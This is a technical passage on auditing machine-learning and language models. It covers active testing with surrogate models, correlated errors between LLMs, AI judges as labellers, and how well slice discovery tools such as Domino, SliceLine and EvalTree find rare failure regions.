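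The paper presents this as a warning about unreliable labels, but it is also the best available experiment on what happens when the tested model and the surrogate share a blind spot. On a mislabelled review, the two models agree with high confidence and the label contradicts both. The calculation would be the same if the label were right and both models were wrong. These reviews made up about 1% of the pool, which was enough to make active testing much worse than uniform sampling, and labelling more reviews widened the gap. With the small Llama as the surrogate, which had less in common with the tested model, active testing did slightly better than uniform sampling on the same reviews.

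An auditor who runs active testing once needs to know how far off the estimate may be. Berrada and colleagues estimate this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted losses already collected and measures how much their average varies. Their nominal 95% intervals for LURE's mean squared error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. But if the audit missed the failure region, the bootstrap makes the estimate look too precise, just as the ordinary standard error does.

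### Longer answers

Berrada and colleagues used tasks with single-word or single-letter answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They first adapted LURE by scoring each question on the surrogate's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the whole answer. With 100 labels, this was no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. One reason is that a surrogate can be sure of an answer but unsure how to phrase it.

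They then switched to semantic entropy, which ignores phrasing. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the auditor groups the answers by meaning and calculates

semantic entropy = −(sum over the groups of share × log(share))

The result is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and it rises the more their meanings differ. LURE still failed to beat uniform sampling, so Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights. When the surrogate's uncertainty is low on a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question has a large weight and can dominate the estimate. They found that these mismatches are systematic, so a better uncertainty score doesn't remove them.

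Their alternative is a stratified audit. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size, from low entropy to high. The auditor then allocates labels by an approximate Neyman rule:

labels in a stratum ∝ size × (square root of [p(1 − p)] + 0.75)

where p is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with the most common one. The rest works like any other stratified audit.

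This design reached the same precision as uniform sampling with 22.9% fewer labels on average. The reduction was 28% on a corrected version of MMLU, where 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 uniformly sampled ones, and 15% on a benchmark of questions about images. When a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the surrogate for the full model on graduate-level science questions, 22 labels matched the precision of 30 uniformly sampled ones.

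There isn't much more to gain from dividing the labels differently. In a further test on the corrected MMLU, Liu and colleagues calculated the ideal allocation from the tested model's true results, which no auditor would have. It removed only about 17% of the squared error under uniform sampling, and their own rule removed about 16%. Proportional allocation, which needs no estimate of p at all, removed about 9%. (At 100 labels their rule even beat the ideal one by five percentage points, so differences of that size are probably noise.)

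The offset of 0.75 keeps the design close to uniform sampling, so it can't do much to help or hurt the search for a failure region. The square root lies between 0 and 0.5, so the sum lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no stratum gets labels at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. In the running example, a failure region in the least-sampled stratum would still get at least 60% of its uniform share of labels, and the chance of detecting it would be at least 62%. In the best case, with the region in the most heavily sampled stratum, the chance of collecting five errors from it would be about 13%.

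It also doesn't use the tested model's answers when choosing what to label. If a surrogate gives the correct drug dose ten times out of ten and the tested model always gives an outdated one, the surrogate's answers have zero entropy and the question looks easy. LURE with the expected-loss score would draw that question often, because the two models disagree.

Liu and colleagues discuss two other methods for language models, both from 2026. AcTracer, by Huang, Song and colleagues, samples in several stages guided by the tested model's internal states, which companies usually don't expose to outside auditors. Its estimate is also not guaranteed to be unbiased. Generative active testing, by Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, turns each input into a true-or-false question, so the surrogate's first token is enough to score the input. It keeps the LURE estimator, including the weights that Liu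 and colleagues blame for the failures.

### Using predictions to steady the estimate

A cheap model's predictions can also improve the estimate itself. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add a proxy, a strong off-the-shelf model that answers every input in the pool. The proxy loss of an output is the loss it would have if the proxy's answer were correct. LURE then averages an adjusted loss in place of the true one:

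adjusted loss = loss − λ × (proxy loss − average proxy loss over the pool)

The auditor can compute the proxy loss for every output without labels, so the average in the formula is exact. The term in brackets averages zero over the pool, which keeps the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the proxy is. If the proxy loss tends to be high where the true loss is high, the correction cancels part of the variation. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. Setting λ to zero gives plain LURE.

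Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four numerical datasets and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions each. It nearly always came closer to the true average loss than uniform sampling, LURE or a surrogate estimator. The main exception was that the surrogate estimator sometimes did better with very few labels. On both image datasets, uniform sampling beat plain LURE, probably because the surrogate was poor at predicting which images had high losses. A poor surrogate harms the new method less because the adjusted losses vary less.

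They also derive confidence intervals that are valid for large samples, both for the method and for its special case, LURE. The bootstrap that Berrada and colleagues use has no such guarantee, because it treats the weighted losses as independent even though each draw depends on the earlier ones.

None of this helps when the proxy repeats the tested model's errors. The proxy loss on such an output is 0 and the true loss is 1, so the adjustment does not reduce the error. If the surrogate repeats the error too, the output also gets a low score.

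### When the surrogate has the same blind spot

All these experiments measure how close the estimate comes to the true average, but none counts the failure regions that the labels uncovered. The case for using active testing to find failure regions therefore depends on how often a surrogate repeats the tested model's errors.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

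The overlap can be larger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These percentages apply only when both models are wrong, so a surrogate that knows the right answer will do better than they suggest. Even a surrogate that is wrong can be useful if it is wrong in a different way, because the disagreement still raises the output's score. To see how much, suppose that in the running example the surrogate disagrees with the tested model on a tenth of the outputs outside the region, and that the auditor draws any output with a disagreement ten times as often as one without. The result then depends on how many of the region's 400 errors the surrogate repeats:

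| Region errors the surrogate repeats | Expected region errors among 400 labels | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 60% | 3.9 | 98% | 34% |
| 87% | 1.8 | 84% | 4% |
| All | 0.8 | 57% | 0.2% |
| (Uniform sampling) | 1.6 | 80% | 2.4% |

Active testing detects the region more often than uniform sampling if the surrogate disagrees on at least a tenth of the region's errors. That threshold is low, but the leaderboard percentages are averages over thousands of unrelated questions, while the errors in a failure region tend to have a common cause. For example, a surrogate will repeat every error about a drug dose if it learned the same outdated dose, and none if it learned the current one. The first and fourth rows are therefore more realistic than the second and third.

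If those are the only two possibilities, active testing is the better way to detect the region only when the auditor is at least 53% sure that the surrogate doesn't share the blind spot. For localisation, a chance of about 2.5% is enough, because uniform sampling so rarely finds five errors.

A surrogate's mistakes can do more harm when sampling departs further from uniform. Berrada and colleagues let an output's chance of being drawn fall as low as a tenth of what it would be under uniform sampling. If the surrogate confidently repeated every error in the region, this would cut the chance of detection to about 15%, the same as with the misleading risk score in the importance-weighting example.

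### A test on rare fraud

The closest thing to a field test of this problem involves credit card fraud. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, estimated the share of fraudulent payments in a pool of 142,404, of which only 223 were fraudulent. The mathematics is the same as for an error rate, with fraud in place of error. A model trained on earlier data estimated each payment's probability of fraud. The 39 fraudulent payments that it rated below 1% correspond to confident errors.

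Wu and colleagues compared five methods by how often their nominal 95% intervals contained the true share, using a budget of 2.5% of the pool, or about 3,560 labels. For the three methods that used the model to choose which payments to label, the intervals contained the true share 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. The rate was 92% for both uniform sampling and a method that used the model's predictions only to adjust the estimate. Using the predictions here made the intervals less reliable only when they determined which payments to label.

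Wu and colleagues suspect that many audits missed the confidently misjudged frauds, which made both the estimate and its stated uncertainty too low. Simple arithmetic supports this hypothesis. Their method made half of its draws uniformly, so it might draw such a payment at only half the uniform rate. At that rate, about 61% of audits would include none of the 39, compared with 38% under uniform sampling. Making half of the draws uniformly, which is the top of the range that Hesterberg uses, was not enough to make the intervals trustworthy.

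On seven other datasets, where the outcomes were less rare or the pool easier, all the methods' intervals were about as reliable as they should be. The new method gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling on five, including two sets of language model benchmarks, and wider ones on two. Unexpectedly, on three of the six datasets where the surrogate could learn from new labels, the first update tended to make its predictions worse, and freezing it improved the results, so an auditor can't assume that a surrogate gets better as the audit goes on.

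Their theory compares the new method with an older one that decides on each payment in turn and can't go back to those it has skipped. The new method's advantage is largest when the model's errors mostly point in the same direction, as can happen when a systematic error is confined to a small subgroup. This is encouraging for finding failure regions, but the proof assumes that the auditor draws outputs according to the true size of the model's errors, and an auditor who knew those sizes would already have found the subgroup.

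### Choosing a surrogate

Choosing a surrogate from a different company than the model being tested may only modestly reduce the errors they share. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but only by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than other models.

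Accuracy matters more, and higher accuracy makes the auditor's job harder. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They took the agreement between two models' answer probabilities and subtracted the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. This correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The remaining agreement still increased with capability.

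A weaker surrogate may therefore be the better choice. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, but the correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was 0.07. The film reviews fit this pattern, with the small Llama succeeding as a surrogate and the large one failing. But a surrogate can be too weak to help. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among the four options per question, so its disagreements with the tested model meant almost nothing.

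An auditor could also use several surrogates. In the Colombian law test, at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All fifteen were wrong on the remaining 1.6%, about a sixth of the best model's errors. For the other five-sixths, at least one model gave the right answer, so an auditor who followed up every disagreement would have had a chance to find the error. A majority vote would have been much less useful, because it was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best model alone.

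Fifteen models produce many disagreements, but most are about mistakes by the other fourteen. Extra models also add less information than they would if their errors were independent. In the estimation task, the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from different models gave about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

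Shared errors also make it risky to let a model supply the labels. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If the surrogate and the judge both share the tested model's blind spot, the surrogate predicts few errors in that region, and the judge marks any errors the auditor does sample there as correct.

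### Letting the data set the uniform share

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) presents a method that is meant to protect the estimate from a bad surrogate by sampling more uniformly when the surrogate looks unreliable. The auditor first labels a batch of outputs and uses it to fit a second model, which predicts the size of the surrogate's error on each input. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture, from pure active sampling at 0 to uniform sampling at 1. The auditor uses the predicted errors to calculate the estimate's expected variance and picks the ρ that minimises it.

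That calculation is circular if the auditor also bases the active draw on the predicted errors. The best ρ is then always 0, because the draw is judged by the same predictions that produced it. Li and colleagues therefore let the true errors differ from the predicted ones by up to a chosen amount, and pick the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance. The larger the allowed difference, the closer the draw comes to uniform.

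In tests on opinion polls, census data and texts that GPT-4o had classified, the robust method was almost always at least as precise as both uniform and active sampling, and was sometimes more precise than both. Ordinary active sampling often gave very wide intervals when it was guided by GPT-4o's stated confidence. Li and colleagues prove that in large samples the variance of the robust estimate is no higher than that of either alternative, provided the auditor's choice of ρ converges on the best value.

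That condition is hard to meet when the surrogate's errors lie in a small, unknown region. In the running example, a first batch of 100 uniform labels has a 33% chance of including at least one of the region's errors. The batch therefore usually gives the second model no evidence that the region is dangerous, and gives the auditor no reason to allow for a large difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this allowance and may be too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

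Li and colleagues recommend combining active and uniform sampling in a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two sampling rates instead of adding shares of them. Suppose active sampling would draw the region's outputs at a tenth of their uniform rate, and ρ is 0.5. With Hesterberg's half-and-half mixture, an auditor would detect the region 59% of the time, as before. With the geometric mixture, the auditor would draw the region's outputs at about 32% of their uniform rate (the square root of a tenth) and detect the region about 40% of the time. The geometric mixture also puts no fixed limit on the weights. It gave more precise estimates in the polling data, but an auditor worried about an unknown region would do better to reserve a fixed share of the labels for uniform draws.

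## How slice discovery tools search for weak subgroups

However an auditor chooses what to label, someone still has to work out what the errors have in common. Slice discovery tools automate this search. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains searched by eye, which gets harder as the number of errors grows. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, shows the 155 mistakes that a standard image classifier made when picking out cars among 50,000 photographs, and notes that finding a trend by looking through them is slow and difficult.

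Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task formally. The tool starts from a trained model and a labelled set of inputs, and has to return one or more subgroups for which

average loss in the subgroup > average loss over all the inputs + ε

where ε is a margin that the user chooses. The members should also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can say what they share. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare the subgroup with the remaining inputs instead, and use a margin of ten percentage points of accuracy for the models they trained. The labelled inputs have to be ones the model was not trained on, because a large model usually gets nearly all of its training data right.

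Coherence is the harder condition to meet. The set of all errors satisfies the inequality because its error rate is 100%, but an auditor can't act on it. The tools differ mainly in how they determine which inputs belong together.

### Combinations of recorded attributes

In a table of patients or loan applicants, each column is an attribute, and a slice is a combination of values such as "country = Germany and gender = male". A wide table has too many combinations to check them all, because each additional value can double the number.

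Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder that works through the combinations level by level, starting with single conditions. For each slice it calculates

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

The tool reports a slice if its effect size reaches a threshold T and a statistical test confirms that the loss is higher inside the slice than outside it. It does not examine narrower slices within a reported slice. It adds one more condition to every other slice and repeats the check. In one example, a model uses census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Its average log loss is 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates, an effect size of 0.33.

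Stopping at the first weak slice keeps the results short, but it can hide a failure region inside that slice. Suppose every output in the running example has a label, and the risky tier of 10,000 outputs corresponds to a recorded attribute, "subject = medicine". The tier's error rate of 4.95% gives it an effect size of about 0.23. With the threshold T at 0.2, Slice Finder reports "medicine" and never reaches the 500-output failure region inside it. With T at 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, it keeps narrowing and can reach the region, whose effect size is about 2.7.

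Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to this stopping rule for the same reason. Their tool ranks all slices by a score instead:

score = α × (error rate inside / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (size of the dataset / size of the slice − 1)

The parameter α sets how much a high error rate counts relative to a large size. The tool can avoid scoring every combination because adding a condition can only remove outputs from a slice. If "medicine" has 10,000 outputs with 495 errors and "Spanish" has 3,000 outputs with 40 errors, then "medicine and Spanish" has at most 3,000 outputs and 40 errors. The tool uses these limits to calculate the highest score that the combination, or any narrower slice within it, could reach. If that score is below the best scores found so far, the tool discards the combination and all narrower slices without scanning the data for them. It also discards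 any slice below a minimum size.

This pruning can greatly shrink the search. In one test on a dataset of 192 million rows, only 209 of the 75.6 million distinct attribute values met the minimum size. The search then covered combinations of up to six conditions in about 42 minutes on a cluster of computers.

However, the minimum size also rules out small failure regions. The default is 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so it would exclude the region in the running example, which is 0.5% of the data, even if every output had a label. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also prunes slices below a minimum size, and Chung and colleagues accept that small slices may disappear when their tool runs on a sample, because they are looking for slices large enough to affect overall quality. An auditor worried about a rare, dangerous failure should lower the limit, although the search will then take longer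 and produce more chance findings.

The score is less of an obstacle. Rearranging the formula shows that a small slice scores above zero only if it holds more than about (1 − α)/α of all the errors. With α at 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, the threshold is a little over 5%, and the region holds 29%. With α at 0.75, the threshold would be 33% and the tool would exclude the region.

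Attribute search suits the fruit-harvest problem because two recorded numbers, 35 and 43, describe the failures exactly. But attribute search tools usually group numbers into ranges first, to avoid creating many tiny slices. That would put 43 in the same range as 44, which the model handled correctly, so the failure rate for the range would be lower than for 43 alone.

### Groups in an embedding space

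Photographs and free text often have no useful recorded attributes. Domino, a tool by Eyuboglu and colleagues, therefore uses a network such as CLIP to turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for groups among the embeddings. CLIP was trained on images and their captions, so it gives a picture and its description similar embeddings.

The next step fits a mixture model, which assumes that each input belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, a typical mix of correct answers and a typical mix of model predictions. The fit of an input to a group is

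share of inputs in the group × P(embedding) × P(correct answer)^γ × P(model's prediction)^γ

with each probability calculated for that group. The algorithm alternates between two operations. It divides each input among the groups according to fit, then recalculates each group's cloud and mixes from its members, and it continues until the groups settle. If γ is zero, the groups reflect content alone. A larger γ favours groups with one kind of error, such as cars that the model took for something else.

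Finally, the tool names each group by averaging its members' embeddings, subtracting the average for their most common class, and picking the closest match to the result from several thousand candidate phrases. Without the subtraction, the best description of any group of cars would probably be "car". On the car classifier, the tool found slices of car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, and one whose images had nothing visible in common.

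Yu and colleagues make coherence part of the quantity that their algorithm maximises. They start from the idea that images or texts of one kind lie on a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the embedding space, so the straight-line distance between two of them can mislead. Their algorithm links each input to its nearest neighbours and gives it a weight w between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise

sum over inputs of (w × loss) + λ × sum over links of (w at one end × w at the other)

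The first sum favours inputs with high losses, and the second favours inputs with many links among themselves. The user sets λ, which balances the two sums, and the largest share of the data that the slice may cover. The inputs with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the user removes that one from the data and runs the algorithm again.

Because the method needs only losses, it works for tasks other than classification. In driving scenes, it found that a pedestrian detector did poorly at night. It also found a slice in which a toxic-comment classifier recognised only 25% of toxic comments, compared with 61% overall. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten others and described the slice as critical of conservatism and supportive of marginalised groups. Yu and colleagues checked this themselves and concluded that the classifier tends to label comments that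 are very positive about minorities as non-toxic, even when the comments are toxic.

The slice always takes up the full share of the pool that the user allows. If that share is 5% of a fully labelled pool, the slice contains 5,000 outputs, and at least nine in ten of them come from outside the running example's failure region. An auditor looking for a small failure region needs to set a small share and run the algorithm several times.

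Embeddings of whole images can miss a failure that depends on one detail. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, describe a car detector that mistook three barrels in a motorcycle's sidecar for a car. An embedding of the street scene captures little about the barrels and is the same for every detection in the picture. The researchers instead embed the area around each detection together with a region twice its size, and cluster only the errors. They then count the correct detections near each cluster, because the detector's failure rate there can't be calculated from errors alone.

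### Named concepts and tested hypotheses

The name for an embedding cluster usually comes from a second model that was not involved in the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that such explanations can be wrong about the cause. Their method is for concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether an input shows named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the answer from those estimates alone.

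The method takes the inputs that the model got wrong and sets the estimate for each concept to "absent" and then to "present" to measure how much the final prediction changes. It keeps the most influential concepts for each class and clusters the errors by the model's estimates of them. To name a cluster, it repeats this test and selects the concepts that most affect whether an input belongs to it, so the name describes something the model used. But the auditor needs a model that predicts from concept estimates, which very few audited systems do, and a labelled set in which people or software have marked every concept. The names also cannot include a cause that is missing from the list of concepts.

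*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order and starts with the description. A language model lists hypotheses about which conditions make the task difficult, such as "bicycle at night". Other hypotheses come from captions that a vision-language model writes for a sample of the images. The tool then asks the vision-language model whether each object fits each hypothesis, and converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1. For each hypothesis, it checks whether errors become more frequent as the score rises among objects scoring above 0.5. It calculates the slope of this trend within a sliding window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

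The check filters out hypotheses that sound plausible but are unrelated to the errors. However, a window may contain as few as five objects, so some steep slopes will be due to chance. Hypotheses can also describe relations that are hard to express as a list of attributes, such as one object hiding part of another.

The same procedure should work for text. An auditor could have a language model propose a subgroup such as "questions about a drug whose recommended dose has changed" and score every question in the pool against that description. Few embeddings would separate those questions from others about drugs. But the procedure can only test subgroups that a person or model thinks of, and a language model is unlikely to suggest that a system fails when it multiplies 35 by 43.

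### Tools for language models

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises a benchmark's questions into a tree of capabilities. A language model first describes the skill each question requires, without mentioning the question's particular content. The tool embeds these descriptions and splits them into clusters, then keeps splitting each cluster until every branch ends in a single question. A language model then names each branch by summarising the branches below it. On a mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes.

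To find weaknesses, the tool starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also below that threshold. If "algebra" is weak only because of "abstract algebra", the tool reports the narrower skill. This avoids the problem with Slice Finder's stopping rule, but the search still ends at branches with too few questions to test.

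*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses slices to decide what to test again after a change to an AI system. The study used a coding agent that repairs software faults, and a benchmark of 500 faults with automatic tests. It described each attempt by ten measurements from the agent's log, such as the share of its time spent testing and whether it kept editing the same file. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate groupings and keeps the best, then divided the faults into 52 to 60 slices. It favoured slices in which the agent behaved similarly and nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. After a change, the developer reruns a few faults from each slice to see which slices have probably got worse.

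Average performance can improve while some slices get worse. In their data, replacing the agent's model with a stronger one raised the share of repaired faults from 56.4% to 63.4%, but the failure rate rose in 13 of 52 slices. Some of these increases may be noise, because each slice has only about ten faults and one or two different results can make it look worse.

Grouping failures by the system's behaviour can connect cases that look unrelated as text. This requires a log of what the system did, which an auditor may not have. One of the ten measurements also requires the correct repair, to compare with the agent's.

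### Regions that the representation hides

All these tools can find a region only if they represent inputs in a way that groups the region's members together and separates them from other inputs. Suppose again that every output in the running example has a label, but that the embedding places the region's 500 outputs among 4,500 similar ones that the system handles normally. The cluster of 5,000 then has an error rate of 8.9%, against 1.0% elsewhere. The difference is noticeable but falls short of a ten-point margin, and the cluster's description fits the normal outputs just as well as the region's. If the region's outputs are instead scattered through half of the pool, that half has an error rate of 1.8%, which would not stand out.

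Giving errors more influence on the grouping, as Domino does with a larger γ, can separate the 400 errors from neighbouring examples. But all they then have in common is that they are errors, so the tool will give them a name that also fits the neighbouring examples, such as "questions about drug doses", when the problem is one drug.

EvalTree's descriptions could hide the same region because they deliberately leave out a question's particular content. Questions about the maximum doses of different drugs get nearly the same description, which helps identify a weak skill but not a single wrong fact.

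Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how much the embedding matters by training models to fail on known slices and changing only the embedding that Domino used. They scored each embedding by the share of the ten best-fitting inputs in each discovered slice that belonged to the known slice. On photographs, CLIP and a network trained on images alone did equally well. Both scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than an embedding taken from the tested model's own internal activity. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading cue, probably because its internal activity then contained information about the cue. For brain recordings, an embedding trained with doctors' reports scored 0.70, compared with 0.53 for one trained without text.

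An auditor can't know in advance which representation will separate an unknown region. Trying several requires no new labels, but each additional one produces more chance patterns to check.

### How many labels the tools need

Slice discovery tools organise errors that someone has already labelled. They do not choose which examples to label, so their published tests rely on having plenty of labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues used tens of thousands of labelled examples at a time, and EvalTree needs a result for every question in the benchmark.

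In the running example, 400 uniform labels include about two outputs from the failure region, which is too few for any of these tools. Domino fitted sixty groups to the car photographs in a 128-dimensional embedding. With 400 labels, sixty groups would average fewer than seven members each, and two points are too few to define a cluster. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the two region members can be linked to each other but to no other region member, so a large group of ordinary outputs will look more compact. A tool that tries many groupings of five or six errors will also often find two that are similar by chance.

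A uniform sample of 2,000 labelled outputs includes about ten from the region, eight of them errors, and about twenty background errors. A tool could find the region from this sample if it accepts groups of ten and the representation separates them. A tool that requires at least 32 members per group would need about 6,400 labels. With only 28 errors, though, an auditor can read them all, which is little work compared with labelling 2,000 outputs. The tools are most useful when there are hundreds of errors or more.

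Slice discovery tools can also use labels from a tilted audit. In the 300-label design, if the auditor guesses the tier correctly, the labels yield as many errors from the region as 3,000 uniform labels would. The auditor then has to compare each slice's error rate with the weighted error rate, because a moderately weak slice might not stand out against the sample's inflated rate.

### Labels from an AI judge

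Labels are easy to get in some audits because a computer can check the answers, as with arithmetic or the coding agent's tests. For other tasks, a language model can act as judge and label the whole pool. The tool then has enough labels, but it searches for groups of outputs that the judge rejects, and those outputs may not be wrong.

Random mistakes by the judge do little harm to the search. Suppose the judge misses 10% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, regardless of topic. It then rejects about 6.2% of the 100,000 outputs in the running example, more than four times the true error rate, so its verdicts can't be used to estimate that rate without a correction. But it rejects 73% of the outputs in the failure region and only 5.9% elsewhere, which makes the region easy to find if the representation separates it from other outputs.

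Mistakes specific to the region are much more harmful. In the table, the judge always rejects 5.9% of outputs outside the region.

| How the judge treats the region | Outputs rejected, of 500 | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of the errors | 365 | 73% |
| Misses 60% of the errors | 165 | 33% |
| Misses 87% of the errors | 57 | 11% |
| Misses all the errors | 5 | 1% |
| Accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one | 100 | 20% |

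With so many labels, a slice discovery tool can still find a region even if the judge misses most of the errors there. If the judge misses all of them, the region looks safer than the rest of the pool, and no slice discovery tool will report it. As with a surrogate, this can happen if the judge and the tested model learned the same outdated drug dose.

The last row describes a judge that applies the outdated dose consistently. It also rejects the 100 answers in which the system gave the current dose, so the region appears as a weak slice for the wrong reason. An auditor who reads the rejected answers will find that they are correct and the judge is wrong, and can then check the answers it accepted. If the system were wrong on all 500 outputs, the judge would reject none of them, and the auditor would have no rejected answers to reveal the judge's error.

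Slice discovery tools can also report false weaknesses where the judge itself tends to err. Zeng and colleagues found an example when they applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In a branch about inclusive and ethical communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The branch contained many toxic requests, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 appeared weak there because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

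A sensible approach is to have the judge label every output and have people check the slices that the tool reports. With 400 human labels, an auditor could check twenty outputs from each of ten slices and keep the other 200 labels for uniform draws from the whole pool. About sixteen of the twenty outputs will be wrong in a slice that matches the failure region, but almost none will be wrong in a slice created by the judge's mistakes.

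The uniform labels are meant to catch errors in regions where the judge misses them. A sample of 200 has a 55% chance of including at least one error from such a region, and the judge's verdicts make it easier to tell that the error comes from there. If the judge misses every error in the region and 10% of errors elsewhere, the errors it accepted in the sample will include on average 0.8 from the region and 0.2 from the background. An error that a person finds and the judge accepted is therefore about four times as likely to come from the region as from the background. If the judge's verdicts are ignored, an error in the sample is more than twice as likely to come from the background as from the region.

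## Whether a discovered slice is real, and how many are missed

A slice discovery tool will usually report some slices whether or not the system has a failure region. To judge its results, an auditor needs to know how often the reported slices are real and how many real ones the tool misses. Tests on ordinary models can't show how many it misses, because nobody has a complete list of those models' weak subgroups. Researchers therefore plant a weakness in a model and check whether the tool finds it.

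### Tests with planted slices

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues built the first large test of this kind to evaluate Domino. The test has 1,235 cases drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases, the weak subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class. In others, the correct answer is correlated with something irrelevant, or part of the subgroup is mislabeled. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while earlier tools identified at most 23%. For photographs, Domino also ranked the slice's correct name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness.

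These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Yu and colleagues ran their own tool and three older ones on the same benchmark. They measured the share of the ten best-fitting inputs that belong to the planted slice, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did to compare embeddings. Their tool scored 61% on rare subgroups, 61% on subgroups with wrong labels and 47% on misleading correlations, compared with 53%, 52% and 36% for Domino.

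A model trained on real data may also have weaknesses that nobody planted. To rule this out, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, generated images of simple shapes such as squares and circles. They trained 100 models to detect squares, and mislabelled images with certain combinations of features so that each model had one to three blindspots. The models were right about 99% of the time outside the blindspots and almost never inside them. Each tool could report ten groups of images. They counted a blindspot as found if the groups with at least 80% of their images inside it together contained at least 80% of its images.

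PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced in the same paper, found 88% of the blindspots, while the three other tools found between 43% and 79%. PlaneSpot reduces the model's internal representation of the images to two dimensions and looks for clusters there. Between 2% and 9% of the reported groups were false, excluding models in which a tool found no blindspot.

Blindspots were much harder to find in models trained on photographs. Plumb and colleagues planted blindspots such as "zebras" and "elephants with people" in these models and lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%, but the best tool still found only 48% of them and the worst found 9%.

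All the tools found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them. Many failures occurred because a tool merged two blindspots into one group, so tests that plant a single weakness probably overstate how well the tools work. Narrower blindspots were also harder to find. In the synthetic images, three of the four tools did worse as the number of features defining a blindspot rose from five to seven, which made the blindspot rarer. In the photographs, all four did worse on combinations of two objects than on single objects.

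The ranking of the tools changes from one test to the next:

| Test | Measure | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumb and colleagues, synthetic images | Blindspots found | 64% | 79% | 88% |
| Plumb and colleagues, photographs | Blindspots found | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| Yu and colleagues, rare subgroups | Ten best-fitting inputs in the planted slice | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Konforti and colleagues, four image datasets | Ten best-fitting inputs in the known slice | 44–75% | 0–25% | not tested |

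PlaneSpot came first in its inventors' tests and last in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. In both studies, the researchers' own tool did best overall. An auditor therefore can't pick a tool by its published score and would do better to run several.

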